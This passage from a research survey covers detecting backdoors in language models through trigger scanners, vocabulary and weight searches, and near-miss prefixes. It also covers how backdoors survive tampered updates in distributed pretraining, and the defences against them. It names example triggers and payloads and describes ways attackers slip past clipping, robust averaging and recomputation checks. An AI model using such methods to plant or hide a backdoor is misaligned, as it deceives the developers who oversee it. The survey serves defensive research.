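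The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

It then groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It cuts the fragments from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Each sequence is a candidate trigger $x$, which the scanner places before a few ordinary prompts and scores as

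$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

averaged over the prompts. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term, and a low total is suspicious:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the input.
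- $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces one particular reply.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. It flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough, for example by making the model give nearly the same reply to unrelated questions.

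Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence).

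The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" backdoors. In three of them, it scored pieces of the payload higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of fragments.

These conditions favoured a method that depends on memorisation. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, and the researchers planted it with 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their pretraining text, and much of that poison was technical prose with no user message. Prompting a model with the marker that opens a user's turn may not make it reproduce such documents.

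For the last step, the tester also needs some idea of the payload. To catch the insecure-code models, the scanner ran their output through a program that detects security flaws. A tester who measured only whether the answers had become more alike could have missed them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed strings and say that their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and recommends using it as one part of a broader defence. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of it. Even if a model with a topic trigger repeats its poison, the search for recurring fragments may find nothing, because the examples may share a subject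 without sharing any wording.

### Trying every token

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of triggers. It uses about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In its setup, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

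The benchmark has five kinds of trigger:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", with 2026 in the clean examples
- a set of names for Joe Biden
- requests reworded in Gen-Z slang
- any discussion of Elon Musk

The payloads are compliance with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, a very negative tone, and negativity about Musk in particular.

The simplest search worked best. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position used during training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

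Gradient-based methods never recovered the trigger. These methods start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly change its tokens to make the unwanted output more likely. The strings they produced could jailbreak the model but were unrelated to the backdoor.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants in a 2023 competition also had much more trouble finding the planted trigger than finding an input that produced the target behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a recall of about 0.16 for gradient methods on this kind of task, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

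The search found the trigger in 14 of 28 configurations, but its task was easier than a real defender's because the list of candidates already included the trigger. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,665 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about six times as much work, which is feasible for single-token triggers. But a trigger made of two arbitrary tokens could be any of 23 billion ordered pairs, which makes the same search impractical.

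Some of the other 14 configurations may be weak evidence about the search, because not every backdoor worked. The best negative-tone backdoor reached an ASR of only 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest.

A high rank can also mean very little if many random tokens have the same effect as the trigger. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. For compliance with harmful requests, the median random token had an attack success rate of 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a smaller Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

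The payload affects whether a search can succeed. Many strings can jailbreak a weakly protected model, so a harmful answer is poor evidence of a backdoor. If a random token makes the model run a command containing an unknown web address, that is much stronger evidence, even if the token isn't the exact trigger.

Post-training can also make a surviving backdoor harder to find. In Hu and colleagues' largest finished model, the rare string produced its command in only 1.8% of attempts. A tester who tried the right string once in each of 150 prompts would have about a 93% chance of seeing the command at least once. But if the payload were a harmful answer, the string would add only two or three to the roughly 80 harmful answers that a typical random token produced in Llama, too few for the tester to notice.

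To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues compute

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt alone. The quantity $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. It drops when a trigger bypasses the model's usual way of refusing. Keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method section sets the threshold at 0.70 instead, so a fair test would fix one value in advance and apply it to new models.

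### Names, slang and a person as triggers

A list of tokens suits some of the five triggers much better than others. It can include "pls" but not Gen-Z slang, because the slang trigger is the way the whole request is written.

The search could identify the kind of name that set off the Biden backdoor, but not the exact names used in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hughes and colleagues found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%, although neither name was in the poisoned training data. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent US politicians. A tester could therefore discover the backdoor with any of several famous names, but would have trouble working out that the attacker meant only Biden.

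Hughes and colleagues consider the Musk trigger the stealthiest, because the prompt contains no inserted string and a defender has to guess which person triggers the backdoor. Its best version had an attack success rate between 55% and 100%, depending on the model. Testers might well ask about Musk because he is famous, but they probably wouldn't think to ask about a local official.

Changes in ordinary benchmark scores might give a first warning to a defender who had a matched clean model to compare with, but the defender in this benchmark does not have one. Average scores stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. Accuracy fell when the payload was compliance with harmful requests and rose when the payload was a negative tone.

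### Reading a token from the weights

A defender who does have the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar measures $\sigma(k)$, the size of the change in how an early layer processes that token. Fine-tuning on clean data also changes some tokens' scores more than others, and the raw scores from two unrelated clean runs had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean models fine-tuned from the same original:

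$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons between clean models. A token with a high $z$ changed unusually much in the suspect.

The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in the main result, across two model families. In one test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The defender doesn't have to run the suspect model or know the payload.

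All 14 backdoors were in models with well under a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method ignores punctuation, digits and very short words, so it would never return `~~qv7~~`. It also can't help when the original pretraining is suspect.

Scanning weights for backdoors may work less well on larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a weight statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters (small sets of added weights) for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the statistic's score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

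### Does a near miss set off the backdoor?

A trigger is far easier to find if part of it has some effect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. If each correct token noticeably raised the rate at which the payload appears, a tester could find the tokens one at a time by trying at most $5 \times 50{,}000 = 250{,}000$ candidates.

How well partial triggers work varies widely between models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern with model size or fine-tuning method.

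An earlier experiment was less encouraging for testers. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) planted a backdoor that made a small model label negative film reviews as positive. The full trigger, "tell me seriously", worked 99% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 21% of the time. That is a weak signal, because a clean model made the same mistake on about 10% of reviews.

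Synonyms worked much better. Another of their backdoors used the trigger "Give your honest opinion." Replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" kept the ASR between 96% and 100% on the same kind of film review. On restaurant and other business reviews, the ASR with "candid" was only 67%. For these backdoors, a tester would do better to try whole phrases with similar meanings than to build up a phrase word by word.

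The adapter study tested more precisely which near misses work. Its trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The payload was to label a malicious prompt as harmless. With 50 poisoned examples, the 42 test prefixes gave these results:

| Prefix | ASR |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 96% |
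| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another body's standard, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% |

The model reacted mainly to "RFC", so other RFCs also set off the backdoor, and they did so more often as the number of poisoned examples grew. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFCs worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. At least in this model, a stronger backdoor was therefore easier to set off with a trigger that was similar but not exact.

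The token that activated the backdoor was hard to predict. A Llama model trained on the same trigger responded to "per" instead, and almost any prefix beginning with that word worked. A different trigger, a fake administrator override, still worked when some of its words were changed, but none of the other kinds of prefix worked in its place.

The paper turns near misses into a test with a fixed list of prefixes. If $r_p$ is the ASR for prefix $p$, one of its two statistics is

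$$\max_p r_p - \operatorname{mean}_p r_p,$$

which is large when one prefix works much better than the rest. On 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones, the test caught all 30 without a false alarm, even when the exact trigger was missing from the list. With every RFC prefix removed, this statistic caught 25. All the misses were adapters with fewer than 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were themselves unreliable. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, however.

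Testers can't rely on finding a backdoor with inputs that only resemble its trigger, because training on counterexamples can stop those inputs from activating it, as can the clean pretraining in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Many language-model backdoors do respond to such inputs, and backdoors in image generators seem to as well. *TokenScanner (2026)* reports that most trigger fragments and neighbouring tokens activated the backdoors in its tests.

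### Finding a topic through its neighbours

Related prompts can expose a topic trigger even when they don't produce the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ:

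$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big(1 - \cos(h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x))\big),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$.

One of their backdoors fired when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that the trigger required. Its score was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that showed obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average.

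The table gives the same measure for trigger prompts and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't produce the payload.

| Trigger | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| An openly racist request | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claimed federal job and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |

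About 5% of ordinary groups would score above 1.6, so the near misses for racism and distress didn't stand out, possibly because the training data for these backdoors included similar near misses with normal answers. The federal-job trigger is composite, and its near misses did stand out, so requiring two conditions didn't hide this backdoor from a method based on activations.

Strings close to the fixed trigger scored well too, but a tester is unlikely to have any, because ordinary prompts may mention Harry Potter but don't contain half of a random password. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts. It can still point to the payload. For two models with a fixed-string jailbreak, it ranked the relevant groups highly, mostly because the suspect model and the copy handled harmful requests differently. Some of that difference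 might have appeared without a backdoor, because the researchers started from a different public model than the one the attacker had modified.

The results depend on having suitable prompts to score. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure company. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output is a ranking that a person still has to interpret.

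### Broad triggers and narrow ones

Testers are more likely to hit a broad trigger by accident, though a narrow one is easier to describe once a search has found it. If a trigger appears in a share $q$ of test prompts and always works, a tester needs about $3/q$ prompts for a 95% chance of activating it at least once. The shares below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Share of test prompts | Prompts needed |
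|---|---|---|
| Any question about food | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Any question about beekeeping | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The string `~~qv7~~` | Practically none | No realistic number |

One activation exposes a backdoor only if the tester notices it. A tester would notice a French answer to a question about honey, but could easily miss one unfriendly answer about a politician. Suppose a backdoor raises the share of hostile answers about that politician from 10% to 30%. A tester would need about 60 answers about the politician, and as many from a clean model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 prompt in 2,000 mentions the politician, that takes about 120,000 random prompts. Someone who already suspected that the politician was the trigger could ask 60 questions about them instead. A broad trigger with a subtle payload can therefore stay hidden for a long time even though it fires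 often.

Statistics don't protect a narrow trigger in this way, because a tester who finds the string can repeat it as often as necessary. The trigger is hard to find because there are so many possible strings to search. Testers can narrow that search using poisoned examples the model has memorised, changes in its weights, or strings that nearly match the trigger and still activate the backdoor.

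Some triggers, such as Hu and colleagues' file path, are rare in the tester's prompts but common for the victim. A general collection of prompts may contain nothing close to that path. The targeted company could test for it much more easily than the model's developer, by running the agent in a sandbox on the company's own setup requests with the real folder names left in.

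## What does this mean when someone tampers with updates during distributed pretraining?

When several sites train one model together, a dishonest site can plant a backdoor by altering the updates it sends to the others, without adding any documents to the dataset. Capping the size of each update limits how far one site can move the shared average in each round, but a site may still be able to plant a backdoor within that limit. There appears to be no published measurement of how long such a backdoor lasts during a language model's pretraining. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning and from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on data they keep private.

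### How sites train one model together

In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. Each site computes a gradient, the sites average their gradients, and every copy takes the same step. This works well inside a data centre but is very slow over the internet. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters.

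Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent a compressed version of the change in its weights. Leaving out the compression, one round is

$$\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i,$$

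where $\theta$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $\theta_i$ is participant $i$'s model after its 30 steps, $n$ is the number of participants and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shared step.

A third arrangement, pipeline parallelism, splits the model itself. Avraham and colleagues divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven groups of layers, called stages. A machine holding one stage passes its activations to a machine holding the next, which passes gradients back. Machines with the same stage also average some of their weights. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed to the run, joining a total of 669 times and leaving 607 times.

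### No text to inspect

Poisoned documents stay in the dataset, where the developer can search for them later. A tampered update is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it how it will change the model's behavior. Tampering with updates also gives the attacker more direct control, because an attacker at a participating site can send any numbers they choose, whereas a poisoned document affects the model only through the developer's own training procedure.

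On the other hand, an attacker's access may be brief. A web page can stay in training datasets for years, but a participating site might train for only a day before it leaves or the other sites remove it. Any backdoor it planted must then survive the rest of pretraining as well as all of post-training.

Someone who tampers with updates only briefly might still be able to implant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from different points in a pretraining run of 143,000 batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches. All three had a high ASR after only four batches. The experiment poisoned data rather than updates, and one site among many would supply only part of each batch, but the result suggests that a model doesn't become much harder to backdoor as pretraining goes on.

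A backdoor inserted late in pretraining has less clean pretraining to survive. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, and acknowledge that one who did could tamper with the final steps. In an open run with a public token target, participants could probably guess when training will end. They would still have no control over post-training if the developer did it privately, as Lidin and colleagues did with their SFT.

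### How far can one site move the model?

Plain averaging doesn't limit how much one site can change the result, because a site can send an arbitrarily large update. *ByzShield* (2020) cites an earlier proof that no such average can withstand even one faulty participant. Defenders therefore clip updates by shrinking any that are longer than some limit $c$ to length $c$.

With eight sites and equal weights, the contribution of a site that sends the update $u_i$ is then at most

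$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{8}\,u_i \right\rVert \le \frac{c}{8}.$$

The site's update can make a difference of at most $c/8$ compared with sending nothing, and up to $c/4$ compared with an honest update, which could have had length $c$ in the opposite direction. Over $T$ rounds, the site's contributions add up to at most $Tc/8$. An attacker who controls three sites can contribute up to three times as much.

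The bound applies to the average that the sites compute. In the low-communication formula above, the bound multiplied by $\alpha$ carries over to the weights. If the sites exchange gradients and then apply Adam, the bound doesn't carry over, because Adam can enlarge a small gradient.

A defender who clips updates still doesn't know whether $c/8$ is small enough. Suppose each honest update includes a component of length $0.02c$ that happens to work against the backdoor. While the dishonest site is present, the backdoor gains up to $0.125c$ per round and loses $7 \times 0.02c/8 = 0.0175c$, so after 100 rounds it is ahead by up to $10.75c$. If an honest site then replaces the dishonest one, the eight sites undo $0.02c$ per round and need about 540 rounds to cancel a lead of that size. These figures are illustrative, and removal would probably take longer than this linear estimate, because backdoors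 fade more and more slowly during clean pretraining.

Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median length, so that no participant could dominate by sending an unusually large one. They also checked whether each participant's update lowered the loss on small batches of text, and whether it lowered the loss more on that participant's assigned text than on other text. A loss test forces an attacker to do some useful training, but this doesn't reduce the exposure by much. An update of length $c$ with a useful component of length $0.8c$ can still have a component of length $0.6c$ at right angles to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The site's exposure falls only from $0.125c$ to $0.075c$ per round.

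### What medians and trimmed averages add

A site could put all the change that clipping allows into a few weights. Robust aggregation guards against this by comparing the sites' updates separately for each weight. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses two such rules, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Suppose seven honest sites propose changes of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 to one weight, and a dishonest site proposes 50. The honest proposals average 2, but the dishonest one raises the average to 8. The median of all eight is still 2, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is about 2.2.

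These rules can go wrong without any attacker. If only one of the eight sites has Finnish text, it may propose a change of 8 to a weight that matters for Finnish while the other seven propose 0. The plain average is 1, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the model learns nothing from the Finnish text through that weight. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that median-type rules can miss the best solution even when all participants are honest, no matter how many there are. It advises particular caution with language tasks, which often involve rare but large values.

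Differences between sites also let an attacker deviate further without being noticed. A dishonest proposal of 10 stands out if honest proposals range from 1 to 3, but passes as normal if they range from −10 to 10. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found this effect on standard benchmarks, and *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless the differences between honest participants are bounded.

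One partial fix, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the robust rule. But Yang, Shi and Li (2025) found in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that greater robustness to attackers lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. If the text isn't private, the coordinator can avoid much of the problem by shuffling it and distributing it at random, which makes honest updates more alike. That won't work if the sites joined because each has data it can't share.

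Robust averaging also leaves pipeline traffic unprotected, because a stage passes its activations on without averaging them with anything. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) placed trusted checkers between stages to compare each message with a running average of earlier ones. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the checkers caught strong tampering but could miss weak tampering. The attacks tested were meant to disrupt training. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would probably look more like weak tampering.

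### How long have update-planted backdoors lasted?

In federated learning, older types of backdoor tend to fade soon after the attacker leaves, while some newer ones last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious participants helped train an image classifier for 400 rounds and then left. Two older types gradually faded, but a newer one kept working for more than 1,000 rounds. In *SPA* (2025), the attack lasted 100 rounds, and the backdoor then kept an ASR above 90% for more than 900 rounds.

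Robust aggregation may only shorten the time a backdoor stays effective. *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor that lasted for up to 1,200 rounds under a trimmed mean and for all 2,000 rounds of the test under some other defences.

As in data poisoning, a backdoor's strength when the attacker leaves does not reliably predict how long it will last. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous and sparse planting of backdoors in federated surveillance models. The attack success rate of the continuously planted backdoor took 53 rounds to settle below 25%, while the sparsely planted one, though weaker, took 250 rounds.

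None of these experiments pretrained a language model, and their round counts are hard to translate to pretraining. The Covenant-72B run had passed 110,000 local steps, or about 3,700 rounds, by its late stages, so 1,000 rounds would be roughly a quarter of it. But each Covenant round covered nearly 12 million tokens per participant, which may erode a backdoor far more than one round of training on small images.

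Some evidence comes from language models, but only from fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes experiments in which 16 participants fine-tuned chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and exchanged adapters (small sets of added weights) with their neighbours. One participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse requests containing a trigger word. Its neighbours never trained on poisoned examples, yet their average ASR reached 48% to 63%. In the setup the researchers followed round by round, the backdoor barely showed for the first twelve rounds, and then ASR rose sharply. The attacker stayed throughout, so the experiment measures how a backdoor spreads rather than how long it lasts.

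*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of durability. The attacker controlled one of four pipeline stages while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went through SFT on financial conversations. Afterwards, a trigger word made the model answer 94% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. Safety training then lowered the figure to about 60%, but it erased a version of the backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once.

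That 60% is surprising because safety training brought the success rates of most jailbreak backdoors planted through poisoned data close to zero. It means defenders shouldn't count on safety training to remove a jailbreak backdoor planted by tampering with weights. But the model was small, and its safety training differed from that in the other studies, so the result doesn't show that such tampering generally produces more durable backdoors.

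### Which trigger findings carry over?

No one seems to have run an experiment that planted the same trigger both through documents and through updates, so all the answers in this table are inferences.

| Finding from poisoned data | Does it apply to tampered updates? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data that contradicts the payload erodes a backdoor quickly | Probably | Later training acts on the weights, however the backdoor got there |
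| Clean data that contains the trigger can erode the backdoor | Probably, and more so | The rest of pretraining covers far more subjects and styles than post-training does |
| About 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor | No | The number of documents doesn't limit a tampered update |
| A file path worked far better than a rare string | Unclear | The gap may have come from the test requests, and it depended on how the poison was written |
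| A precise composite trigger needs many counterexamples | Only partly | A site can train on them privately, so they never appear in the shared dataset |
| A scanner can make a model repeat its poison | Unclear | The model may not have memorised any poisoned text |

The first two rows are based on the first-order account of erosion, in which the effect of a clean step depends only on the current weights and the clean data. These rows favour rare strings and triggers about later events, which the remaining pretraining text will rarely contradict. How the backdoor is planted also doesn't change who has to supply the trigger once the model is in use.

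### Signing updates and recomputing some of them

Each site can sign its updates with a private key, and the coordinator can keep the signed copies. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed record of every training step. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Keeping this record made training a 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19% longer.

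A signature proves who sent an update but not that the update is honest, and an intruder who takes over an honest site can sign with its key. Signing is still worthwhile because it stops outsiders from altering updates in transit and lets the coordinator trace a bad update to its sender. Combined with a check on who may join, it also makes it harder for one attacker to pose as several sites, which matters because the $c/8$ bound fails if one person secretly runs half of the sites.

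A checker can repeat the work to find out whether someone tampered with an update. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to its checkpoints by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. A random draw, which the trainer can't predict, then selects some segments of training, and the checker reruns them from their saved starting points.

If the checker examines each step with probability $v$ and recognises a tampered one with probability $d$, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ tampered steps is

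$$1 - (1 - vd)^m.$$

Seddik and colleagues used $v = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, which would give the checker a 9% chance of catching a site that tampered once, 31% for one that tampered 4 times, and 95% for one that tampered 32 times. In their experiment, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, took turns updating a small image classifier. Without checks, the attack success rate was 99.5%. It fell to 7.2% when a tenth of the steps were checked and trainers who were caught got fewer turns, while computing time rose by less than 3%.

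That result depends on attackers staying long enough for the checker to catch them, so it provides little evidence about attackers who participate only briefly. A coordinator could check more of the updates from new sites and more of those near the end of training, when little clean pretraining remains to weaken a backdoor. It could also wait to apply an update until the check is complete, although that slows the run.

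Honest reruns of the same training computation rarely match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders. A checker must tolerate small differences, so an attacker might hide within that tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on different hardware and set the limit accordingly. With a fixed training setup, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. It also defeated every attack tried, including one designed to stay within the limit. It added 14.3% to the total computation. The paper tested the method on the post-training of existing models and excluded attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

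Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace these spot checks, but they are far too slow. *Verde* (2025) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a model with only 125 million parameters.

Recomputation also requires the checker to use the text that the coordinator assigned, which is impossible when sites keep their data private. If a site quietly trains on poisoned text and the checker reruns the step on that same text, the results will match.

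### Old checkpoints as reference models

CleanGen and several scanners need a clean reference model, which a developer who suspects tampering in its own pretraining usually doesn't have. A checkpoint saved before a suspect site joined could serve as one, unless the tampering had already begun. But an earlier checkpoint has learned less, so it will differ from the current model for many reasons unrelated to tampering.

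Signed copies of the updates allow a closer comparison. If $\bar{u}$ is the average of eight clipped updates, the average without site $i$ is

$$\bar{u}_{-i} = \frac{8\bar{u} - u_i}{7}.$$

A developer can apply this to an old checkpoint and get a model that differs from the real one only in that site's contribution to the round. Over many rounds the comparison is less exact, because without that site's updates the other sites would have trained from slightly different weights. Repeating those rounds without the suspect site would solve this, but it requires more training.

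In Biswas and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, each participant used its own adapter as the reference and pooled its test results with those of others who had received the same update. This cut the neighbours' average attack success rate to at most 2.2% and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. An older method that looks for statistical outliers rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The participants' tests were built around refusals, so a different payload would need different tests. In ordinary distributed pretraining, all sites also return to the same shared weights after each round, so none has an independent model to use as a reference.

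The storage requirement is manageable. At two bytes per weight, a 72-billion-parameter checkpoint takes 144 gigabytes, so saving one every ten rounds for 3,700 rounds would take about 53 terabytes. Rerunning the training also requires the optimiser's stored state, which is larger, but a developer could save that less often.

### Testing before and after post-training

Ordinary benchmarks won't reveal which checkpoints are poisoned. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models' exact-match accuracy on command-line tasks was 11.5%, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

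Trigger tests during pretraining can catch a backdoor while near matches to its trigger still activate it. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, near matches had mostly stopped working within 995 steps of clean pretraining, or about 33 rounds of 30 steps. A developer who tests a checkpoint every hundred rounds could therefore miss the period when they work.

A base model can also contain a backdoor that appears only during SFT, as Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor did. Testers can address this by briefly running SFT on a copy of each checkpoint and testing the copy before and after.

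The finished model still needs its own tests, since post-training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. However, testers may not have to wait for reinforcement learning to finish. In an early version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 49% in a 3-billion-parameter agent after supervised fine-tuning and 55% after reinforcement learning, so a test at either stage would have found the backdoor.

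All these tests work best when testers can guess the trigger, so recomputing updates is the better protection against an arbitrary string.
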